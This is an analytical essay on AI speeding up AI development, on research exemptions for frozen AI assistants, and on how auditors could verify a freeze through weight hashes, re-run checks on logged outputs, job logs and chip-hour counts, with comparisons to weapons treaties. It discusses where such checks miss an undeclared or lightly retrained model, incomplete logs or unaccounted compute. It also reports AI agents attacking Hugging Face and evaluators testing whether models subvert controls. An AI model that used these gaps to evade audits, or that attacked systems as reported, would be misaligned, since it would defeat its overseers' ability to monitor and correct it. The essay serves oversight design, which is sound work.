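Limits on weights, training jobs and compute restrict what the assistant does, but not what people do with its findings. Suppose the agent in the lying experiment obeys every rule. Its weights stay fixed, a person approves each run, and the small model never leaves the research server. The agent reports that the model lied less when each false claim in its training examples was paired with a true one. An engineer reads the report and adds 3,000 such pairs to the flagship's training data. The successor is more reliable because of an AI system's finding, even though no AI system trained it.

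Stricter rules on weights or jobs would not close this route, because only a sentence describing the finding passes from the experiment to the product, and nobody has to mislabel anything for that to happen.

### How a finding reaches the next model

An assistant that fixes or speeds up training code helps every team that uses the code. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that Anthropic's models now clearly beat people at speeding up model training when both have the same time limit. According to gentic.news's summary of a June 2026 Anthropic report, Claude Opus 4 made the test code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

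Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems but solve few complex debugging problems. The closest public success at debugging involved failed requests to a model, not training code. Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of these errors by a factor of 1,000, work that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

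Data-cleaning methods are easier to copy. In the ten-failure study, most of the agents' methods were simple rules for filtering the target model's own answers, and a person can send such a rule to another project in a one-line email. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of the text used in a model's main training gives a one-time gain. They think AI could more readily automate the supply of data for later stages.

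A clear public example of AI reward design comes from robotics. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions, the short programs that score a robot's behaviour during training. They trained controllers in simulation with each version, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the code, without any change to its own weights. Its reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks.

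AI can also build the environments in which models practise. In 2025, John Yang and colleagues made about 50,000 practice problems by planting bugs in working open-source programs, using language models among other methods. They could check whether a model had fixed a bug by running the program's existing tests. A safety team that wants to catch models cheating on programming tests has to build very similar environments.

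Understanding how a model works can help people build a successor that needs less computation, and researchers have already done this without AI help. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, the parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tests of this ability to find what some less computationally demanding designs lacked, then built a design that included it. Their hybrid model generated text 2.4 times as fast as a standard transformer. An AI assistant with read-only access could do the analysis part of that work today.

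### Human feedback: a safety method that became a product method

The most important honest leak so far also happened without AI systems doing the research. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, looked for a way to give an AI system goals that nobody could write as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and chose the better clip in each pair. One program learned to predict those choices, and another learned to act in ways the first predicted the person would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

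OpenAI applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version on human feedback took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

A safety exemption in 2017 would rightly have covered the backflip experiment. Blocking later use of its method would have kept a very successful product off the market, but it would also have denied developers one of their main ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. The same training served both purposes, so no reviewer could have approved only the safety use.

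### How much AI speeds up development

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for three unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes the report at length.

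METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own caveats. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. According to Fist and Khan, Epoch AI's own index showed no recent speed-up as of August.

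METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot account for how long it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind these conclusions, so outsiders largely have to trust the 80% estimate.

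Anthropic's own measures vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, eight times as much code still implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

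The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence.

Anthropic's published estimates are much lower. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

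The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

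### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace does not mean that progress will keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. Their condition is

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

where *r* is how much research effort improves algorithms, *e* is how much one extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort, and *k* is how much better algorithms raise the index. They set *r* at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate *k* at 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score.

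Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and makes research 9% more productive. Algorithms then become about 9% more efficient, which adds almost 0.6 points to the next model. Those 0.6 points add about 0.35 to the one after that, and the gains keep shrinking until they total about 2.4 points, including the first. The loop sustains itself only if each point produces at least one more, which requires *e* to be about 15% or higher.

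The 9% is their rough estimate of the current value of *e*. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which its models gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect *e* to rise as models improve. At 15% a point, five points would double productivity. If Anthropic's newest internal model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, its employees' latest poll answers, taken at face value, would put the loop above the threshold.

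The acceleration could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that part's compute tenfold reduces the total by 45%, and even cutting it to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers are not confident about this because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

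### How much of the speed-up a training ban would reach

Suppose a developer's pace is 1 without AI help and 1 + *a* with it. Let *s* be the share of *a* that comes from ideas and code that the assistant can produce without running any training and that people then apply. A ban on AI-run training removes at most (1 − *s*) × *a*, and may remove less because people could start the same training runs themselves. Findings from the ten-failure study would fall in the 1 − *s* share even though people would apply them, because the agents had to train models to get them.

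METR's estimates give a value for *a*. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, *a* is 0.8, and other causes add the remaining 0.2.

| Share *s* | Largest reduction from the ban | Pace that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.92 |

In a year, the developer would still make progress that would have taken 23 months at its old pace if *s* is 0.9, or about 19 months if *s* is 0.5.

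Nobody has published a measurement of *s*. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who takes METR to conclude that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both statements suggest that *s* is well above half. But "assistance" is not the same as *s*, because an assistant working under close supervision may still start training runs.

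A company could estimate *s* by recording whether a person or an agent launched each training run, and where each change to the flagship model's recipe came from. METR already had access to internal records that attribute progress to particular staff, and to documents on autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more, which would lower *s*. A ban would probably raise *s* again, because researchers would switch to the kinds of help that remained legal.

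The same share also determines whether a ban could stop a self-sustaining loop. If the ban leaves a fraction *s* of AI's help, the research gain per index point falls from *e* to *s* × *e*. Suppose *e* reaches 20%, above the 15% threshold. If *s* is 0.5, the ban cuts the gain to 10% and the loop dies out. But if *s* is 0.9, the gain is still 18% and the loop continues, even though every AI system obeys the ban.

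### Remedies and what they cost safety work

A company could separate the people who use assistants for safety research from those who train its products. But a method that stops a model from lying helps only once it is applied to the flagship model, so some findings have to reach the product team. A named reviewer could pass on the honesty data and hold back a faster training method. That would stop incidental gains in speed, but human-feedback training would have passed any such review. The separation would also burden the safety team considerably. It would have to maintain its own copy of the training code to keep its bug fixes from reaching the product team, and it would lose daily contact with the people who know how the flagship works. Staff who change teams would still take what they know with them.

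Under a delayed-use rule, a company would wait a fixed time before using each finding internally. Suppose it starts a major training run every 120 days and findings arrive evenly. A 14-day hold keeps about 12% of them out of the next run, and a 60-day hold keeps out half. Those findings go into the following run instead, so after the first affected run, each run again gets 120 days' worth of findings, though they are older. The hold therefore sets progress back once, and slows the later pace only to the extent that findings build on one another. Safety repairs would be delayed too, so the next model could have a known fault that isn't fixed until the model after it. Exempting repairs would require a reviewer to decide what counts as one.

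Delaying the training run itself has a similar weakness but hinders safety work less. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, which helped it move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues. Anything its researchers learn in the meantime can still go into the January run.

Publishing every finding would remove the developer's private advantage and let outside safety researchers use the results. It would not slow successor models, because every competitor could apply the findings too. McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's report on these grounds, saying that a full account risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Safety teams would also have to write up work they would otherwise use at once, and would reveal test questions that later models might learn to recognise. Companies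 can publish measurements more safely than methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures such as the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would help determine *s* without telling a competitor how to train a better model.

The last remedy limits which requests an assistant may answer. A rule could forbid requests whose goal is a faster program, a cheaper model or a higher score on a general benchmark. These are fairly easy to recognise because they come with a number to improve. They also include the optimisation work where Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most. Safety teams would have to speed up their own experiments by hand, but that may be bearable, since the first quarter of the attempts in the ten-failure study produced about four-fifths of the final gain.

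The rule could not sensibly cover debugging, because a team whose training run crashes needs to find the fault, no matter who else uses the code. It would also miss questions that look like pure science, such as how a model recalls an earlier word, and it would allow the finding about paired claims, which came from a question about lying.

Whether that last gap counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the restriction. Fist and Khan propose identifying the automated research that poses severe risks and encouraging companies to move people and compute from it into safety work and practical uses of AI. They want this safety work partly because it would let automation continue more safely, so their plan succeeds if an honesty finding improves the successor. For someone who wants to stop AI systems from improving their successors at all, the same improvement violates the principle, and only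 ending the training of successors would reliably prevent it.

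## Checking that the assistant stayed frozen

Every exception that relies on a frozen assistant needs someone to check that the assistant stayed frozen. The developer could first file a fingerprint of the assistant's weights. An auditor could then test whether that model wrote the answers in the developer's logs, match the logged computing jobs to the projects the developer declared, and compare the total computing in the logs with what the developer's chips could have done.

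Suppose the company that ran the lying experiment says its safety teams used only one assistant that spring, a frozen model finished on 1 March.

### What a hash of the weights proves

A hash works as a fingerprint because changing a single weight produces a completely different string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. The string also reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can give it to an auditor and keep the model secret. Wang's proposed filing rule for waiting periods depends on this.

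If the company files the hash on 1 March and shows the auditor a file with the same hash on 1 June, that file existed on 1 March and hasn't changed since. The model is therefore at least three months old, which is what the auditor needs to know to apply a waiting period or an age limit. The hash doesn't show when training ended, but filing late can only make a model look younger than it is.

The hash covers nothing outside the file, so the filing also needs entries for adapters, which a freeze forbids, and for prompts, tools and notes, which it allows. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the word "specification" for everything that fixes how a model should produce its output. It includes the model's architecture and weights, the precision of its arithmetic, and the settings that control its random choice of words. A filing for a safety exemption could extend that list:

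| Item | May it change during a freeze? | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | A hash |
| Adapters, steering vectors and other added numbers | No | A hash of each, or a statement that there are none |
| Precision and sampling settings | Yes, with notice | The settings, which the auditor needs for the next step |
| Code that runs the model | Yes, with notice | A hash of each version |
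| Prompts, tools and notes | Yes | Dated copies |

Even a complete filing doesn't tell the auditor which model is answering the researchers' requests.

### Re-running a sample of answers

The auditor can check this by giving the filed weights an input from the logs and comparing the new answer with the logged one. The answers can differ even if the weights are the same, because chips round each result, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The order a chip uses depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt on a model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to choose the most likely word every time.

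One response is to remove the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system whose output depends only on the model, the hardware, the prompt, the random seed and the sampling settings, so every honest re-run matches to the last bit. Any mismatch is then evidence of a fault or a lie. But according to *LLM-42* (2026), forcing one fixed order of additions on every token slows the chips by giving up much of their parallel processing. The paper's method instead lets the model generate text at close to normal speed, checks the tokens before releasing them, and goes back when they fail the check. Both methods require the company to change how it runs its models.

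Karvonen and colleagues leave the company's system as it is and tolerate small differences. Their method relies on a procedure many systems use to choose each token. The model scores every candidate, then the program adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed used to generate the random numbers can reproduce them.

Suppose the filed model scores "honest" at 2.0 and "truthful" at 1.8, and the seed supplies the random numbers 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.9, so the model writes "truthful". Rounding might change the scores to 2.01 and 1.79 in the auditor's re-run, but the totals would be 2.31 and 2.89, so the word would still be "truthful". If the log has "honest" instead, the logged word's total is 0.58 below the highest, which is far more than rounding normally causes.

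A single large gap is weak evidence that the assistant has changed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) found that a related score labelled about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens from one model as maximally suspicious, so an honest answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about one such token. The auditor therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs on trusted machines.

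Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model from a copy whose weights had been compressed to four bits each, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Here it counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate results at lower precision, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the 30-billion-weight model, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the smallest changes on matching hardware, but the method sometimes missed them when the honest runs used for comparison came from different types of chip.

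The company can make the test more sensitive by saving a compressed record of the model's activations as it runs. The auditor then needs only two tokens to detect the four-bit copy.

These results don't fully show whether the test can verify a freeze, because the researchers tested compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs but not a lightly retrained copy of the same model. A copy that seldom chooses different words would be harder to detect, so 300 tokens may not be enough. Before relying on the test, an auditor should fine-tune a copy of the filed model and count how often the test detects the change.

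The auditor feeds the whole logged answer to the model at once and scores every position in a single pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating the text. A cryptographic proof could convince an outsider without revealing the weights, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take more than nine days.

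Checking the assistant by re-running its outputs requires the weights and the seeds, so an outsider cannot do it on a model whose weights are secret. Rinberg and colleagues describe a way to do it inside a company. One server logs every input and output along with the seed, the exact model release and the code version. A separate, isolated server re-runs a random selection, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. They designed this to catch someone smuggling out a model's weights inside ordinary answers, but the same equipment could check that an assistant stayed frozen. Someone independent would have to choose the sample and read the results, because otherwise the company would be checking itself.

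Re-running an answer shows which model wrote it. It cannot show whether the log contains every answer.

### How many answers to check

If a share *p* of the logged answers comes from an undeclared model, and a check on such an answer detects it with probability *d*, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 1% and *d* is 90%. Each check then has a 0.9% chance of finding the undeclared model. The chance that 500 checks all miss it is 0.991⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.1%, so the auditor has about a 99% chance of finding it. If the undeclared model wrote only 0.1% of the answers, the auditor would need about 5,100 checks for the same chance, and at 0.01%, about 51,000.

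Checking 500 answers would cost a few hundred dollars at most. An agent's answer may come with 100,000 tokens of earlier text that the auditor also has to process. That makes 50 million tokens in all, at a few dollars per million.

False alarms are a bigger problem. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 500 checks on an honest company would raise about five alarms. The chance of at least one would be about 99%, the same as the chance of catching the company that used an undeclared model. The auditor therefore has to retest every flagged answer on the same type of chip the company used. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, the chance of wrongly accusing an honest company falls to about 5%, while the chance of finding the undeclared model drops only from 98.9% to 98.3%.

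Rinberg and colleagues set a higher standard and ask how large a sample must be to contain at least 1,000 bad messages. If 1% of messages are bad, the sample must have a little over 100,000 messages. They assume a terabyte of text a day in messages averaging two kilobytes, so the sample would be about 0.02% of one day's messages.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the logs are complete. The 1% is a share of *logged* answers, so an answer missing from the log can never be sampled, however many checks the auditor runs. Rinberg and colleagues make the same assumption and also require a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

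The auditor also has to sample at random from the whole period, and the company must not be able to predict or influence the selection. If the undeclared model ran only in the last week of May, an auditor who sampled only April would miss it.

Finally, the formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to detect an undeclared model. But if an undeclared model is so similar to the filed one that the test can hardly tell them apart, all 500 checks will probably miss it. Anyone reporting 99% confidence should therefore specify which kinds of model the 90% applies to.

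### Matching jobs to declared projects

The re-run covers what the assistant wrote, while job logs show what ran on the company's chips, including the training runs the assistant launched. For each job, the program that assigns work to the chips can record the start and end times, the number of chips, who or what launched it, the project it belongs to, and the hashes of its code and of any model it loaded or saved.

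The auditor compares these entries with the company's declarations. Suppose the team declared that the lying experiment would fine-tune the small model up to 30 times, on two million tokens each time, and delete the results after a month. The log has 33 runs under that project, three more than declared. Two of the extra runs have the same code and data as runs that crashed, so they are restarts. The third began from a different parent model, and the team has to explain it.

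The auditor can also use the log to test the freeze directly. Every training job loads one model and saves another, so the hashes form a family tree. If a job started from the assistant's weights, the auditor can trace the resulting model and see whether it was later used as an assistant. The tree also shows the date of the last training job behind each new model, which the auditor can use to check when a waiting period should have started.

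A program can do nearly all of this matching by comparing hashes, dates and sizes. The part that requires judgement should be kept small, because reviewers with too much to read may hand it to AI assistants, and relying on AI assistants to audit AI assistants brings back the problem of circular trust. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

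Job logs don't reveal whether a declared purpose is true. They also don't reveal whether chips did work that the scheduler never recorded.

### Counting chip-hours

A company's chips can do only so much work in a month, so the auditor can add up the logged work and see how much time is left over. This is an imaginary April for a company with 1,000 chips:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 430,000 |
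| Declared training and research jobs | 210,000 |
| Idle time, repairs and restarts | 50,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |
| **Total (1,000 chips × 720 hours)** | **720,000** |

The unexplained remainder of chip time is the closest thing the auditor has to a test of whether the logs are complete, because unlogged answers and training runs also use chip time. If the other entries were accurate, a remainder of zero would mean that nothing significant was missing.

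Zero is not realistic, though, and a small percentage can be a lot of computation. At the sustained rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second used earlier, 30,000 chip-hours come to about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 4% of the month's total, but it is enough for four training runs of 10²² FLOP, the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval. It is also enough for 60,000 half-hour runs like those in the ten-failure study. For a company with 100,000 chips, a 1% accounting error comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP a month, the level above which the treaty would ban a run.

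Compute accounting can therefore rule out a large undeclared training run at a modest-sized company, but it becomes less useful as the company grows or the runs shrink. It suits a treaty better than a safety exemption, because most experiments under an exemption are tiny.

The total also has to come from a source other than the scheduler. Purchase records, rental contracts and electricity meters can help establish it. Scher and colleagues would find chips by similar means. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, while governments develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into them.

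Barnett would ideally have monitoring that tells training apart from inference without being too invasive. He says a government that doesn't trust such monitoring could demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, have the chips switched off and let inspectors confirm it. Those measures are for rival states. An ordinary safety exemption could not justify switching off the chips, and a company would resist full visibility because its workloads reveal how it trains its models.

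Counting hours does not tell the auditor what the declared hours achieved, and it misses any chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

More generally, the four steps show what ran but not why. Suppose the agent in the lying experiment spends one weekend training the small model to be honest and the next training it to solve mathematics problems. Both times, the assistant's hash is the same, its logged answers pass the re-run test, and the jobs have the same parent model, size and chip-hours. To tell the two weekends apart, someone has to read the training data or talk to the people involved, which takes much closer access than the four steps do.

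### What evaluators can see today

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company with some of the access an employee has. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR had, that testing a model only shortly before its release misses the risks of using it internally. Such testing would also miss the risks of a frozen assistant, which works inside the company and may never be used by the public.

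Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" to Anthropic and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

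Anthropic says it needs evaluators because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, and it describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Job logs and chip counts are that kind of information, so any audit of a freeze will probably be private, with the public seeing only its conclusions.

METR has already obtained close to the information needed to check a waiting period. During its separate 11-week study of Anthropic's pace, it learned of three recent unreleased models and roughly when their training ended. The Indian Express gives the dates as July, August to September, and September to October. Checking a 14-day wait would require exact dates, but the study shows that a company can tell outsiders about unreleased models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning,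 according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on the evaluation. It includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The individual agreements are narrower:

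- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls. They can send queries to checkpoints from the middle of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The agreement limits them to particular claims, models and periods.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can sample its checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It also plans to assess the company's monitoring.
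- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire is examining the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on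 the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge. In a later post on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz says neither company has entirely kept the commitment, partly because companies have intellectual property to hide.

These restrictions matter more for some parts of an audit than for others. An evaluator with the weights, the seeds and an unedited log can compare hashes and re-run answers without interviewing anyone. Private messages and unplanned conversations matter far more for finding out why a team ran a job. Von Arx says employee interviews "help you find your blind spots."

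The agreements also make technical evidence easier to publish than information from employees. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A failed re-run would probably meet the second condition. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

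The four OpenAI assessments examine how models behave and whether safeguards work, but none is designed to establish which model worked on which project. Those are sensible priorities for a company whose agents recently attacked another company. But a government that adopted an exemption for frozen assistants could not assume that the existing evaluators were enforcing it.

### Who could confirm the 14-day wait

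Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic is keeping to its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the wait, recording which jobs used the new model, or publishing the record. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge whether work counts as capabilities or safety research, but that judgement is useful only if the evaluator sees all the work.

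The complaint is fair, and Anthropic could answer most of it easily. The company could give its METR team the hash of each new frontier model on the day training ends. Two weeks later, the team could use the job log to list every project that had used a model with that hash. It could then publish the two dates, the number of projects and the number it considered capabilities work. A competitor could not learn how to train a better model from those figures. The team would still not know whether the log was complete, and counting chip-hours would not settle that for a company of Anthropic's size.

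Anthropic could add some assurance by reporting on the 14-day wait in its regular filings, now that its shares trade publicly. Investors and regulators could then hold it to that statement, which they cannot easily do with an essay. Tech Trenches applies similar reasoning to a different promise, the postponement of Anthropic's next training run. The writer believes Anthropic did postpone something, because its stock-market prospectus described a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

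## Research exemptions in weapons and conservation treaties

An auditor can find out which assistant a team ran, and on which chips, far more easily than why the team ran it. Governments have had the same trouble for decades with several treaties that ban something harmful but allow a little of it for research, because other governments then have to judge whether the research is genuine. People who draft rules for AI already borrow from these treaties. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed ban on superintelligence, takes the structure of its governing bodies from the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

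### Chemical weapons: a cap, named sites and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it. The treaty's research exemption is part of its definition of a chemical weapon, which covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as research, and the types and quantities "are consistent with such purposes".

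The permitted purposes are broad and include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals (testing gas masks, for example), military uses that don't rely on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement. This breadth is tolerable because the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the purpose. A government could not justify holding 50 tonnes of nerve agent by saying it was testing masks, because no mask programme needs that much.

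The treaty also sets numerical limits on the chemicals in Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous ones, which includes mustard gas and nerve agents such as sarin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also sets out where a country may make them.

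| Place of production | Yearly limit | Permitted purposes | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | The national limit of 1 tonne | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Yes |
| One further facility | 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

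The main facility also has to use small equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production line may not run continuously. An inspector can check these limits by looking at the equipment, without relying on the production records.

A government must send the OPCW the location and detailed diagrams of a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. Each year it declares in advance what the facility will make and why, and afterward it reports what the facility made, used and stored. Inspectors visit and install monitoring instruments. At the smaller declared facilities, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose.

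Under these rules, twenty laboratories making 99 grams each could produce almost two kilograms a year without declaring any of it, although the total would still count towards the national limit of one tonne. That is little for an army but a very large amount for an assassin. Governments presumably accepted this risk because they would otherwise have had to inspect every university chemist who needed a trace of a toxin.

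Even so, the rules got in the way of ordinary medicine. A country has to give 30 days' notice before it sends any Schedule 1 chemical abroad. One of the chemicals is saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories also need in tiny amounts for tests. In 1999 the members changed the treaty so that a shipment of up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use needs notice only by the time of transfer, and left the other rules unchanged.

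### How the chemical exemption has worked

The OPCW (2025) reported 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 11 of them (39%) that year and spent about 21 inspector-days on each. They visited only about 3% of the ordinary chemical plants open to inspection and spent about eight inspector-days on each. They recorded no uncertainties at the 200 industrial sites they inspected, though 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

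Reporting on Schedule 1 chemicals is also mostly in order. According to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025), 21 of the 24 countries required to file Schedule 1 plans for 2026 did so on time. Countries declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both sender and receiver reported 28 of them. Reporting was much worse for less dangerous chemicals, where 567 of 807 larger transfers showed discrepancies. These may be mostly bookkeeping errors, but so many of them would make a real diversion hard to notice.

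Countries have also made little use of the exemption. Eight of them declared about 70,494 tonnes of the most serious category of chemical weapons, withdrew 2.9 tonnes for permitted purposes, and destroyed the rest under OPCW supervision.

Most of the serious violations have happened outside the declared system. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, and the OPCW then spent more than a decade trying to establish its full extent. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, and work on six chemical warfare agents. By the end of 2024, OPCW staff had raised 26 issues, of which 19 remained open.

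In 2018, inspectors found a controlled chemical at a branch of the Syrian Scientific Studies and Research Centre. By their eleventh round of inspections, in November 2024, they still had no adequate explanation of how it got there.

The government fell the following month. Inspectors had suspected for years that it was hiding information, and the OPCW (2026) has consistently reported that Syria's original declaration was neither accurate nor complete. Since the government fell, OPCW teams have visited eight undeclared locations with the new authorities' help, a kind of access they did not have before. The OPCW says what they learned supports its earlier conclusion that the old government withheld information.

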